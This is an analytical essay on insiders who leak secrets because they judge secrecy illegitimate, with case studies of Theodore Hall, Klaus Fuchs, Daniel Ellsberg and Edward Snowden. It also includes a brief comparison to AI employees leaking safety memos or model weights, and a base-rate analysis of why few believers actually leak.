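# Insiders Who Leak Because They Judge Secrecy Illegitimate

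## What a principled leak is

A principled leak is an unauthorised disclosure that an insider makes mainly because they judge the secrecy illegitimate, whether or not that judgement is right. In late 1944 Theodore Hall, a young physicist on the American atomic bomb project, gave a friend a written description of implosion, a way of setting off the bomb, to pass to the Soviet Union. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst, gave The New York Times a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Both men thought the secrecy was wrong, but Ellsberg showed the public what its government had done, while Soviet physicists learned from Hall how to build a weapon.

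Ellsberg exposed conduct, disclosing what an institution had done or concealed so that others could judge it, while Hall handed over technology, disclosing a protected capability so that others could use it. The same belief about secrecy can motivate either act. How well that belief predicts whether a person will leak is a separate question, and a harder one than it appears from the famous cases.

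### Leaks, whistleblowing and espionage

In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) found no settled definition of a leak among scholars or journalists and proposed a working one. He defines a leak as a government insider's targeted disclosure to a member of the media of information that law, policy or convention keeps confidential, made outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity. He excludes disclosure to foreign powers, which he regards as espionage "in the traditional sense". The definition fits the daily exchanges between Washington officials and reporters that Pozen set out to explain, but it fits principled leakers less well. Edward Snowden, the contractor who in 2013 gave journalists documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), named himself as the source four days after the first story. Hall never went to the press. Both men fit a broader definition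 of a leak as an insider's unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to anyone not entitled to it.

Whether a disclosure counts as whistleblowing depends on what it is about. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) defines whistleblowing as intentionally disclosing information about suspected illegal or unethical conduct. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) similarly describes a member of an organisation exposing corruption, fraud or abuse of power within it. Neither definition requires anyone to break a rule. Joseph Darby, the army reservist who reported the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison, was a whistleblower but not a leaker, because he took his information to the Army's own criminal investigators. They were an internal channel, meaning an authorised route for a complaint, such as a manager, inspector general, board or legislative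 committee.

Espionage differs from a principled leak mainly in its recipient and purpose. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, tie it to the knowing intention of passing information to an enemy. Delmas, drawing on the legal scholar Youngjae Lee, argues that spies and traitors try to undermine the core resources the state needs to protect itself, whereas whistleblowers challenge how officials use those resources and for what ends. American law does not follow this distinction closely, so an espionage charge is poor evidence of a spy's motive. The central statute on leaking began as part of the Espionage Act of 1917 and, as Pozen points out, covers much conduct that looks nothing like spying. In 2010 prosecutors used the Act to charge Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had given a newspaper documents that, according to Delmas, the agency classified only afterwards. They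 dropped those charges just before trial, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

A principled leak can fall under any of these headings, because motive alone defines it. Hall's leak was also espionage, and Ellsberg's was also whistleblowing. An official who leaks to flatter a reporter is only a leaker, and a clerk who sells documents to a foreign embassy for money is a spy but not a principled leaker. *Leaking and Legitimacy* (Kwoka, 2015) repeats the researcher Stephen Hess's list of common motives for leaking: self-importance, currying favour with a reporter, influencing a policy, revenge, testing a reaction, and revealing a perceived abuse. Only the last comes close to principle, so ordinary leaks are poor evidence about principled ones.

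People also have mixed motives, which is why the definition needs the word "mainly". Kumar and Santoro propose a harm test, which a discloser passes if he expects to suffer more from the disclosure than he gains from it. Someone who passes probably did not leak for profit. But a vengeful employee might also pass, and Kumar and Santoro accept that people with blameworthy motives can do so. A historian still has to judge motive from what the leaker said, when he said it, and what he chose to take.

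### Legitimacy, and four ways to object

Legitimacy here means people's belief that an authority or rule has a right to their obedience, apart from any reward or punishment. Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, traces the idea to the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that successful rulers try to win the consent of the governed rather than rely on brute force alone. On Tyler's account, a person who finds a rule legitimate feels obliged to follow it and is willing to set self-interest aside. Secrecy depends heavily on this sense of obligation, because some 4.9 million people held US security clearances in October 2012, by the official count that Kwoka cites, and no agency can monitor what that many people read.

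Legitimacy here is a belief, so an insider can feel bound by an unjust rule or reject a sound one. (Philosophers, including Delmas, also use the word for whether a state actually deserves obedience.) An insider can also accept the state as a whole but reject a particular use of secrecy. Snowden, for example, rejected the secrecy around a surveillance programme but said he was defending the Constitution.

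There are at least four objections that an insider might have, and they point towards different kinds of disclosure.

The simplest reason to judge secrecy illegitimate is that it hides wrongdoing. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave the website WikiLeaks a video of an American helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two employees of the news agency Reuters. Someone who objects for this reason wants the conduct to stop, and internal channels exist for such complaints. Kumar and Santoro quote American statutory wording that covers breaches of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If an internal complaint stops the conduct, the insider has little reason left to leak.

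Other insiders think that the public has a right to decide, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Delmas's account includes leaks made for this reason. In one of her examples, she objects to the White House's denial that it had a tally of deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, though the tally was not wrong in itself. Federal judges disagreed about whether the NSA's domestic programme was lawful, but she thinks this does not weaken Snowden's case, because his point was that the public ought to have known. Internal channels are poorly suited to this objection, because an inspector general's finding on whether a programme breaks the rules does not give the public a say.

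Hall objected to any one country having the capability alone. In 1997 the Spokesman-Review quoted a statement in which he said that during 1944 he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. According to the Nuclear Museum, he also thought that countries should share atomic information. This objection doesn't require an accusation of wrongdoing. Publicity would not have resolved it either, because a monopoly ends only when someone else gets the weapon. The objection therefore leads directly to handing over technology. Acting on it tends to put a person on the spy's side of Delmas's line, since a rival with the same weapon weakens the state's means of protecting itself.

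Finally, an insider may object that the people under the rule never agreed to it. One reply is that the insider did agree, by signing as a condition of employment. Pozen notes that commentators cite this consent to explain why American courts protect leakers so much less than the journalists who publish their leaks. Delmas answers that a promise's moral weight depends partly on its content, and that Snowden swore an oath to the Constitution, not to secrecy, though she grants that one could still reasonably say he had a professional duty of confidentiality. One could add that people usually sign before they know what they will have to keep secret.

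Kwoka argues that the American rules on classification, freedom of information and whistleblowing look procedurally unfair because the people who decide are not neutral and the people affected have little part in the process. This objection can apply to anything the rules cover, which may help explain why Manning and Snowden released huge collections that included many records they barely knew, while Ellsberg released a study he had worked on.

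The line between conduct and technology is fairly easy to draw in an AI company. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download. Withholding is a developer's decision not to publish weights, methods or information about risks. An employee who objects to withholding might leak a memo about a failed safety test, which exposes conduct, or copy out the weights, which hands over technology. Delmas asks leakers to edit documents to limit the harm, and the employee could do this by blacking out names in the memo. Weights can't really be edited this way, because removing enough to make the file safe would also stop the model from working.

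### From belief to leak

Kwoka comes closest to stating the hypothesis that a loss of legitimacy causes principled leaks. She is careful about it: her evidence, largely what known leakers did and said, suggests a causal link and does not establish one. Spelled out as a chain, the hypothesis has five links:

1. Belief. The insider thinks the secrecy illegitimate.
2. Access. The insider can reach the material that the objection is about.
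3. Loss of faith in alternatives. Complaining, resigning or waiting seems useless.
4. Means of disclosure. There is a way to copy the material and someone to take it.
5. Willingness to bear the cost, which may be a career or a prison term.

If any link is missing, the leak does not happen. Someone who believes the secrecy is illegitimate but lacks access has nothing to leak, and someone who trusts the inspector general will go there first. Manning took a concern about detainees of the Iraqi police to a superior, who said to "drop it". An insider cannot easily predict the punishment. Pozen counts roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the ninety-six years after 1917, yet a military court sentenced Manning to thirty-five years. The links can also form in a different order. Access often comes before belief, since people have to see the documents to be appalled by them, and a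 brushed-off complaint may convince someone that the secrecy is illegitimate.

Researchers on protest have found a similar gap between sympathy and action. Klandermans and Oegema, who studied the Dutch peace movement, distinguished four reasons for staying away from a mass demonstration: no sympathy for the movement, no contact from its recruiters, no motivation, and practical barriers. Only the first concerns what people believe about the cause. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, go further and treat radical opinion and radical action as two separate pyramids. Their reason, according to START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, is that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act, while many people without those ideas join in radical action. The 99 percent figure does not apply to leaking, which is not terrorism, but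 there is a similar gap between opinion and action.

Invented numbers make it clearer. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 insiders and 1,000 of them think its secrecy illegitimate. Over some period two people leak, both of them among the 1,000. The chain might thin out like this:

| Link | Share who pass it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 10% of 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Access to the relevant material | 50% | 500 |
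| Loss of faith in alternatives | 20% | 100 |
| Means of disclosure | 20% | 20 |
| Willingness to bear the cost | 10% | 2 |

Anyone who interviews the leakers will find that 100% of them held the belief. Anyone who follows the believers will find that 0.2% of them leaked. Both figures are correct. They are different conditional probabilities, and the base rate connects them, meaning the share of all people with access to a secret who leak it in a given period. Here the base rate is 2 in 10,000, or 0.0002. By Bayes' rule:

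P(leak | belief) = P(belief | leak) × P(leak) / P(belief) = 1 × 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002

The belief helps predict who leaks. Believers leaked at ten times the rate of the staff as a whole, and none of the other 9,000 leaked. It is still a poor way to pick out leakers, because a security officer who watched every believer would watch 998 people who kept the secret. The number of leakers can also change while the number of believers stays the same. If a botched internal inquiry raised the share of people who have lost faith in alternatives from 20% to 40%, and the other shares held, the organisation would have four leakers instead of two.

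A rate of 0.2% is not very reassuring when one person can take an archive. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to occur too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it alone. The risk grows with the number of insiders who believe secrecy is illegitimate.

Slight evidence suggests that many more insiders judge secrecy illegitimate than leak. Delmas cites a television documentary according to which most NSA employees who knew about the domestic surveillance programme opposed it. Several tried internal channels, and very few went to the press. But employees could oppose the programme and still accept that someone had the right to keep it secret, so it is unknown how many of them judged the secrecy illegitimate.

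Most of what is known about leakers comes from leakers, so it bears on the share of leakers who judged the secrecy illegitimate (the 100%) and hardly at all on the share of people with that belief who leak (the 0.2%). Case histories can show the order of events and what a person said about motive, ideally at the time and not years later in self-defence, but they cannot give a rate. Databases of cases can show how often ideology appears alongside money or resentment, but only among people whose names became public, so they also leave out those who held the belief and stayed silent. Surveys can include these silent believers and estimate how common the belief is. Experiments can test whether unfair treatment makes people readier to break a rule, but telling a researcher they would break one, or breaking a small one in a laboratory, is very different from copying a classified file.

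Formal models can calculate how the risk of a leak changes with the number of insiders, given assumptions that someone else has to check. Moral argument can address whether an objection to secrecy is sound, but an unsound objection may motivate people just as strongly. Historical records can show whether institutions changed their rules after the major leaks and whether trust recovered. But wars, elections and new technology also affected trust in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the leaks caused.

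## Theodore Hall and the atomic bomb

Historians have better evidence of Theodore Hall's motives than the much later accounts they often have to rely on with leakers. When Hall first told a Soviet contact about the atomic bomb in October 1944, the contact asked him why and wrote down the answer that day. Hall explained himself again in 1997 and 1998, in his seventies, and the explanations don't quite match.

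### Finding someone to tell

Hall was an 18-year-old from Harvard when he arrived in January 1944 at Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory where American scientists were designing the bomb. Recruits learned almost nothing about the work beforehand. Roy Glauber, who came from Harvard at about the same age and time, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Roy Glauber's Interview* (2013) that nobody mentioned a bomb to him until he was inside the laboratory. Hall also agreed to keep the work secret before he knew what it was.

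That October he went home to New York on leave. The best record of the next few days comes from Soviet intelligence files, which the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev copied by hand into *Yellow Notebook No.1* in the 1990s. Hall had already written a report on the laboratory. According to a cable from the Soviet intelligence station in New York, his friend Saville Sax, a member of the Young Communist League, suggested handing it over.

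Hall had trouble finding someone to take his information about the bomb. He did not want to walk into the Soviet consulate, so he tried Artkino, a distributor of Soviet films. Its director refused to discuss military matters and sent him to Sergei Kurnakov, who wrote about the war for a Russian-language newspaper. The Nuclear Museum says Hall started at the Communist Party's office, but Kurnakov checked the Artkino story with the director. Kurnakov was not a KGB officer, though the CIA's *Venona Part II Selected Messages 1939 1957* describes him as an agent with significant responsibilities for Soviet networks.

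The two met at Kurnakov's home on 23 October, three days after Hall's nineteenth birthday. They talked about general matters for almost an hour while Hall grew more nervous and began biting his nails. Then he described the bomb and produced the report. Kurnakov suspected a trap but took it anyway, and his wife went out, pretending to go shopping, to look for anyone watching the building. After several days Kurnakov had still not introduced him to a Soviet official, so Hall sent Sax to the consulate with a copy. Moscow replied in November that the report was of great interest.

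The fourth of the five links between belief and leak, a means of disclosure, came closest to failing. Hall had the conviction and the access, but he needed a tip from a film distributor to find a way to pass on the information.

### What he passed on, and how he escaped prosecution

Kurnakov understood the weapon in Hall's first report as "a kind of cannon within a bomb". That sounds like the simpler of the two American designs, which fired one piece of uranium into another. The more valuable secret was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel argued in their 1997 book *Bombshell* that Hall was the first to reveal it. By their account, as The Spokesman-Review reported it, he handed Sax a description of it in New Mexico in late 1944.

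The files suggest a later date. In January 1945 the New York station told Moscow that Hall had met none of its people except Kurnakov, and the first courier trip in Vassiliev's notes is one Sax made in the spring. Sax copied Hall's notes onto a newspaper, using milk as invisible ink, and burned the original. The officer who developed the copy could not read every word and complained about the method, but he rated the material very valuable. According to a cable in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, it included a list of eight sites working on the bomb and a short description of four ways to separate uranium. Another courier, Lona Cohen, travelled to New Mexico that summer to collect more.

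American codebreakers later deciphered some of the station's cables in a project called Venona, and one cable named Hall. The FBI questioned him and Sax in 1951. Robert McQueen, the agent who interrogated Hall, was convinced of his guilt but never found enough evidence to prosecute, according to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets*. Hall told the BBC in 1998 that he had simply picked up his coat and left, expecting handcuffs before he reached the lift. The cable was no use in court, because producing it would have told Moscow that the Americans were reading its messages. (Moscow already knew, Spartacus Educational notes, from its own spies Kim Philby and William Weisband.)

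Hall moved to Cambridge in 1962 and had a distinguished career in biophysics. The first public release of Venona translations came in July 1995, as the CIA's *Venona* (1996) records. Albright and Kunstel then worked out that the agent "Mlad" was Hall. Senator Moynihan (1997) told Congress that Michael Dobbs of The Washington Post had independently done the same.

### Two versions of the motive

Hall's reasons survive in five versions:

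| When Hall gave the reason | Who wrote it down | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| October 1944 | Kurnakov, the same day | He would trust only the Soviet Union with such a weapon. Since nobody could take it away from the other countries, the Soviets should know about it and follow its progress, so that nobody could blackmail them at a peace conference. |
| 1947 | His wife Joan, decades later | America might become "very reactionary" after the war and use a monopoly to dictate to the world. |
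| 1997, statement | Hall | An American monopoly would be dangerous if a depression followed the war. |
| 1997, memorandum | Hall | Communists and Roosevelt's supporters were on the same side against fascism, and the Soviet economy had achieved a great deal. He wanted to close off the danger of the "bad guys" taking over. |
| 1998, CNN | Hall | A monopoly could turn any one nation into a menace, as Nazi Germany had become. |

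The 1944 version comes from a report that Kurnakov wrote on 23 October and the New York station sent to Moscow on 7 December. Half a century later, Vassiliev copied long passages of it into a notebook while gathering material for *The Haunted Wood*, a 1999 history he wrote with Allen Weinstein. Spartacus Educational reprints an older English translation that gives the wrong month, November. The notebook has the fullest version, but nobody outside the Russian services can compare it with the original. According to the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Publishes The Vassiliev Notebooks Online*, Vassiliev's access was limited and the KGB archive remains closed. Hall's words have passed through Kurnakov's memory, Vassiliev's copying and a translator, so the exact wording is unreliable, though the gist is probably sound.

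Both men also had reasons to slant their accounts. Hall was trying to win over a suspicious stranger who sympathised with Moscow, and Kurnakov wanted his superiors to think he had found a sincere recruit. But Kurnakov recorded some awkward details. Hall had lost enthusiasm for the Young Communist League because he found its leaders narrow-minded, and he worried that people would stop striving once communism had made life good. Kurnakov also admitted that he could not make out Hall's current politics, which he would have had no reason to invent if he wanted to impress Moscow.

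Other witnesses disagree about Hall's politics. Glauber told the Nuclear Museum that Hall had seemed "contemptuous of the Soviet Union" at Harvard. Cecil Phillips, a Venona codebreaker, told PBS that Hall certainly felt he was a communist. Both could be right if Hall believed in communism and disliked the people running it.

Hall was already making a version of the monopoly argument in 1944, when he feared that the Soviet Union could be blackmailed. His short public statement of 1997 leaves out his earlier trust in the Soviet Union, and that omission changes the nature of the objection. Someone who objects to any monopoly would also object to a Soviet one, but the nineteen-year-old in Kurnakov's report would apparently have preferred that only the Soviets have the bomb. He objected to keeping the secret from this particular ally, and much less to secrecy itself.

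Hall's public statement differs even more from the record on what he did. He wrote that he had contemplated only a "brief encounter", just to tell the Soviets that the project existed. In Kurnakov's account, Hall brought a written report, offered to arrange further meetings, and said that the principle of the bomb was common knowledge and that news of the practical experiments mattered most. This discrepancy is harder to blame on Kurnakov, because Hall's report itself reached Moscow.

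Hall may have been sincere in his 1997 explanation. In 1944 the Soviet Union was an ally doing much of the fighting against Hitler, and trusting it was a fairly ordinary opinion. By 1997 the general case against a nuclear monopoly was far easier to defend than faith in Stalin's government, and Hall conceded that he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state. He wrote frankly about his old sympathies in his longer memorandum. Still, the change in his account shows how people can come to describe their motives as more principled without inventing them. When leakers left no record at the time, a late explanation is good evidence of what they would now defend but weaker evidence of what moved them.

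### Klaus Fuchs and party loyalty

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to America with the British scientists, gave the Soviets more than Hall did. His motive looks much more like loyalty. In January 1944 Moscow informed its New York station that Soviet military intelligence had recruited him in August 1941, on the recommendation of a senior German Communist, and that he worked "on an ideological basis". (The historian John Earl Haynes, in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), puts the recruitment in 1943, but the file in Vassiliev's notes is closer to the event.)

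In August 1941 the United States was not yet at war and nobody had an atomic bomb, so the fear of a monopoly that Hall described cannot be why Fuchs started spying. Fuchs might have felt that Britain had no right to keep such work from the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded two months earlier. That reason would have weakened once the war ended, yet Haynes says Fuchs kept spying in Britain afterwards.

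Money doesn't explain Fuchs's spying either. He accepted occasional gifts early on, but in February 1945 he turned down $1,000, saying that the Soviets needed it more. He would therefore pass Kumar and Santoro's harm test about as easily as Hall, so the test does not distinguish an objection to secrecy from devotion to a party. If Fuchs did object to secrecy, the objection seems to have followed from his devotion to the party. On the available evidence, Fuchs was an ideological spy, while Hall was a principled leaker with strong political sympathies.

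### Colleagues who kept the secret

Hall's worry was common among people who never leaked. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted full publicity and international cooperation on atomic energy, and he was convinced that the Soviets would spare no effort to catch up. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal when they met in September 1944, about a month before Hall went to see Kurnakov. Bohr had access to the highest authorities, and he kept the secret even after failing to persuade them.

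Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, say its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left at the end of 1944, once it was clear Germany would have no bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, sent the government a secret memorandum, now called the Franck Report. They argued that America could not keep its lead for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. They asked for a public demonstration of the bomb and international control.

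These men shared Hall's fear of an arms race or a monopoly, but not necessarily his view of who had the right to decide. Bohr asked heads of government to change the policy, and so accepted that it was theirs to change. Counting everyone who worried about the bomb would therefore overstate how many insiders judged the secrecy illegitimate but did not leak.

Glauber is a closer match, if the files are right about him. In June 1945 the New York station passed on a story from Sax about Glauber, who had shared a room with Hall earlier that year. According to Sax, Glauber had complained to Hall about keeping the bomb secret from the Soviets and said he would tell them if he had the chance. Hall hinted that he had taken steps to do so and asked what Glauber planned to do. Glauber got scared, took back what he had said and moved out two weeks later. Hall concluded that Glauber shared his beliefs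 but could not act when there was risk involved.

This is third-hand, and Hall had reason to assure his handlers that Glauber would not report him. Glauber told the Nuclear Museum that he was not aware of any Soviet sympathies in Hall and never understood what Hall was involved in. If Sax's story is true, though, it is about as close to a controlled comparison as history is likely to offer, because the two men shared an age, university, workplace and opinion but differed at the last step, the willingness to accept the consequences.

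Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, apparently kept the same opinion about sharing the bomb with the Soviet Union but did not always act on it. In 1943 he brought a Communist organiser notes on his work and offered to help the Soviets. The FBI had bugged the organiser's house, as Haynes told the Nuclear Museum, and Weinberg lost his place on the project. When a Soviet agent sounded him out in October 1945, he agreed that the Soviets should have atomic bombs but refused to help supply the plans. He argued that security was too tight, that discovery would damage US-Soviet relations, and that any accomplice might be an informer. By then he also had no direct access to the plans.

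It is hard to say how many people at Los Alamos thought like this. David Greenglass, an army machinist there who also spied for the Soviets, reported in late 1944 that left-wing colleagues were very displeased with the efforts to keep information from the Russians, and that some thought it necessary to inform them. A Soviet source in Washington wrote in October 1945 that most of the younger physicists opposed secrecy, and that some were threatening to stop work unless the government shared the secret with other countries. But both sources were telling Moscow what it wanted to hear, and the second wrote after Hiroshima, when open debate had become possible.

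Four people at Los Alamos are now known to have passed secrets to the Soviets: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, whose role came to light much later. Improbable Research's *Interview with Roy Glauber about Oppenheimer* (2023) quotes a figure of 1,400 for the laboratory's staff. On that figure, about 3 in 1,000 leaked during the war, or fewer than 1 in 1,000 if only Hall counts as a principled leaker. If a tenth of the staff shared Hall's view of the secrecy, which is purely a guess, then about 97% of them kept the secret even if all four leakers came from that group.

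The number of leakers may be higher. Some cover names in the Venona cables are still unidentified. In August 1944 Moscow scolded its New York station for letting an unknown person deliver a top-secret document on the bomb without finding out who it was.

### What the espionage changed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to the historian Houghton, American officials and scientists had generally put the earliest probable date at 1953, almost four years later. That gap reflects the forecasters' mistakes as well as Soviet spying. In 1945 most American atomic scientists had guessed that the Soviets would need four or five years, which was about right.

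A better estimate compares the actual date of the Soviet bomb with the date the Soviets would have built one without spies. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, thought it could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies that spying saved two or three years. Haynes gives no figure but explains how spying saved time. Soviet physicists already understood the theory but lacked the engineering. The Americans had tried several methods for most steps and hit many dead ends. Knowing which methods worked let the Soviets build a bomb much faster and at a fraction of the cost, in a country wrecked by the war.

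Hall's own share is smaller and much harder to estimate. Moynihan credited him with crucial details that let the Soviets copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. But Fuchs was working on the same weapon and knew far more about it, and the New York station observed in July 1945 that its reports from Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass mostly overlapped. The overlap was still useful, because three sources who agree are unlikely all to be planting false information. If Hall had stayed silent, the Soviets would still have had Fuchs's reports but less reason to believe them, which might have delayed their bomb by months or not at all. Soviet progress also depended on how much of the intelligence their scientists used. According to an intelligence plan from about October 1945, they had barely used some 3,000 pages of stolen material.

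Hall's defenders think his spying made the world safer. Joan Hall wrote that he, Fuchs and others "probably helped to stave off a violent crisis for several decades". Dave Lindorff's book on Hall, discussed in WHYY's *Atomic Angst and the Teenage Spy*, goes further in its subtitle, which calls him the spy who "May Have Saved the World". Defenders usually argue that a Soviet bomb deterred the United States from using its own.

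The dates limit how much of this can be true. Almost everyone agrees that the Soviets would have built a bomb anyway, so the spies deserve credit or blame only for speeding it up. Holloway estimates that without them the bomb would have come in 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949. The Soviets would therefore have had a bomb during the decades of peace that followed, with or without the spies.

The Korean War began in 1950, during that period. Haynes notes that when Stalin finally allowed North Korea to invade the South, he cited three changes: the Communist victory in China, an American speech that left South Korea outside the area the United States would defend, and the Soviet bomb, which he thought would stop President Truman from responding with atomic weapons. Hall's defenders also rely on the bomb's deterrent effect. If the Soviet bomb did restrain Truman, it may have prevented a nuclear attack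 during the war, but Stalin's expectation that it would do so helped persuade him to permit the war. Nobody can say with confidence which effect was larger.

Haynes also thinks it mattered that Stalin, rather than a successor, got the bomb. That objection, too, depends on how much time the spies saved the Soviets. Stalin died in March 1953, so he would have lived to see a Soviet bomb built without the spies if they saved two or three years, but not if they saved four.

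Hall could not have known any of this in October 1944. The depression and the fascist America he feared never arrived, and he wrote in his memorandum that the danger "probably wouldn't happen anyhow". So he gave a weapon design to a government he misjudged, to guard against something he thought unlikely. A good outcome in Korea would not make his forecast sound. A design, like a set of model weights, also cannot be taken back once someone else has it. But Joan Hall recalled him saying that it would be better to make a mistake, even one that ruined the rest of his life, than to do nothing out of timidity.

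## The Pentagon Papers and the Snowden documents

Daniel Ellsberg and Edward Snowden both exposed government conduct, and both are much better documented than Theodore Hall. Ellsberg wrote memoirs and stood trial, while the NSA searched Snowden's email and a congressional committee spent two years on his case. This evidence makes it possible to ask when each man went from disliking a policy to thinking that officials had no right to keep it secret. The timing matters because a reason he adopted after he started copying files can't explain why he started.

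### Ellsberg reads the study

Ellsberg was an economist and former Marine officer who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He joined the Pentagon in 1964, helped plan the escalation of the war in Vietnam, and spent two years in South Vietnam as a civilian official. By the time he returned to RAND in 1967, he thought the war was a stalemate. He still accepted secrecy in general but would break it for a tactical purpose. By his own account, in March 1968 he passed classified figures on enemy strength to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at The New York Times, hoping to prevent further escalation. That was a leak to influence policy, one of the ordinary motives on Stephen Hess's list.

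Ellsberg got access to the Pentagon Papers through his job. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, ordered a history of American decisions on Vietnam since 1945. About three dozen analysts under Leslie Gelb, a Pentagon official, produced 47 volumes totalling some 7,000 pages. Ellsberg drafted a part on President Kennedy's 1961 decisions, and in 1969 he obtained the whole study for research at RAND on the lessons of the war.

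Before reading the Pentagon Papers, Ellsberg had assumed, as many critics of the war did, that one president after another had blundered into it on optimistic advice. The study persuaded him that presidents from Truman to Johnson had heard realistic warnings, pressed on anyway and misled the public about the prospects. A well-informed adviser ought to stay inside if presidents lacked good information, but if they had had it all along, more confidential advice was useless and only Congress and the voters could stop the war. They could hardly do that without knowing what the presidents had known.

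In the late summer of 1969, friends with inside knowledge told Ellsberg that President Nixon, who had promised to end the war, was prepared to escalate it. Around the same time, at a pacifist conference at Haverford College, Ellsberg heard Randy Kehler, a young draft resister, say that he expected to go to prison. Ellsberg later described leaving the hall in tears and asking himself what he could do if he accepted prison too. The study had already changed his beliefs, but Kehler apparently made him willing to go to prison for acting on them.

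On 1 October Ellsberg took the first volumes of the study out of his office safe, and he and Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague, photocopied them overnight at an advertising agency. The copying went on for months. That October Ellsberg and five RAND colleagues also published a letter calling for a complete American withdrawal within a year. All six risked their careers by opposing the war in public, but only Ellsberg copied the study. The letter was about the war, however, so signing it did not commit the other five to any view about secrecy.

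### Senators, then newspapers

Ellsberg first wanted a member of Congress to release the study, partly because the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In November 1969 he began giving it to J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the war. The Pentagon refused Fulbright's requests for an official copy, and he would not publish the one he had. In 1970 Ellsberg unsuccessfully urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to read the study. Early in 1971 Senator George McGovern showed interest but then backed out.

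Fulbright's committee was an internal channel, but Ellsberg used it irregularly because he had no authority to copy the documents he gave its chairman. Even so, about seventeen months passed between the first night of copying and his approach to Sheehan in March 1971, and he spent much of that time looking for someone in office to take on the study. The delay is good evidence that he was not after attention or revenge, since either motive would have given him little reason to wait.

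Ellsberg let Sheehan read the papers but not copy them, because he wanted a commitment that the Times would publish. Sheehan secretly copied them, as he admitted in an account that the Times published only after Sheehan died in 2021. So even a leaker who chooses a journalist carefully can lose control of the documents to that journalist.

Ellsberg withheld from the newspapers four volumes on secret peace contacts with North Vietnam because he did not want to disrupt negotiations. In effect, he separated past decisions, which he thought the public was entitled to judge, from diplomacy that was still going on. Decades later he disclosed that he had also copied papers on American nuclear war plans and had meant to release them after the Vietnam study. His brother hid them at a rubbish dump, and a storm swept them away. Ellsberg wanted to expose plans he thought monstrous, but the Soviet Union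 might also have learned something from them about how America would fight.

### The injunction and the trial

The New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers on 13 June 1971. After three instalments the Nixon administration obtained a court order to stop it, and Ellsberg, by then in hiding, gave copies to The Washington Post and several other newspapers. The Supreme Court heard the case on 26 June. Four days later, in New York Times v. United States, it ruled by six votes to three that the government had not justified stopping publication in advance. The justices did not decide whether Ellsberg had the right to hand over the study, and two of the six in the majority suggested that prosecutions might still succeed.

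Prosecutors charged Ellsberg and Russo with conspiracy, theft and breaches of the Espionage Act, and Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison. In May 1973 Judge William Matthew Byrne dismissed the case for government misconduct, after learning that a White House team had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist and that the government had overheard Ellsberg on a wiretap and lost the records. During the trial, one of Nixon's aides had also sounded Byrne out about becoming director of the FBI. Because of the dismissal, the jury never decided whether Ellsberg had committed a crime.

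The legal outcomes are therefore weak evidence of whether Ellsberg was right. Erwin Griswold, the government lawyer who had argued for the injunction, provided better evidence on harm when he wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. But he was judging the volumes that Ellsberg chose to release, and that choice may partly explain why they did so little damage.

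### When Snowden made up his mind

Snowden worked on the NSA's computer systems for two contractors, Dell and then Booz Allen Hamilton. In June 2013, soon after the first stories appeared, he told The Guardian that the public, rather than officials, should decide whether the surveillance programmes were right. In October he told The New York Times that finding a 2009 inspector general's report on warrantless wiretapping under President George W. Bush had convinced him that senior officials could break the law in secret and go unpunished.

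In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans, which was untrue. Snowden later called this testimony his "breaking point", but the dates make it hard to accept as the reason he began. Most of those dates come from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), a report hostile to Snowden that members of both parties endorsed.

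| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2009–10 | Snowden tells a co-worker that the government has overreached on surveillance, as the co-worker later remembers it |
| June 2012 | He quarrels with an NSA manager by email and receives a reprimand |
| 12 July 2012 | He begins mass downloading |
| December 2012 | He writes to Glenn Greenwald, a journalist at The Guardian, under a false name |
| January 2013 | He contacts Laura Poitras, a film-maker |
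| March 2013 | Clapper testifies; later that month Snowden moves to Booz Allen |
| 5 April 2013 | He emails the NSA's lawyers |
| 19 May 2013 | He flies to Hong Kong |
| 5 June 2013 | Greenwald publishes the first story |

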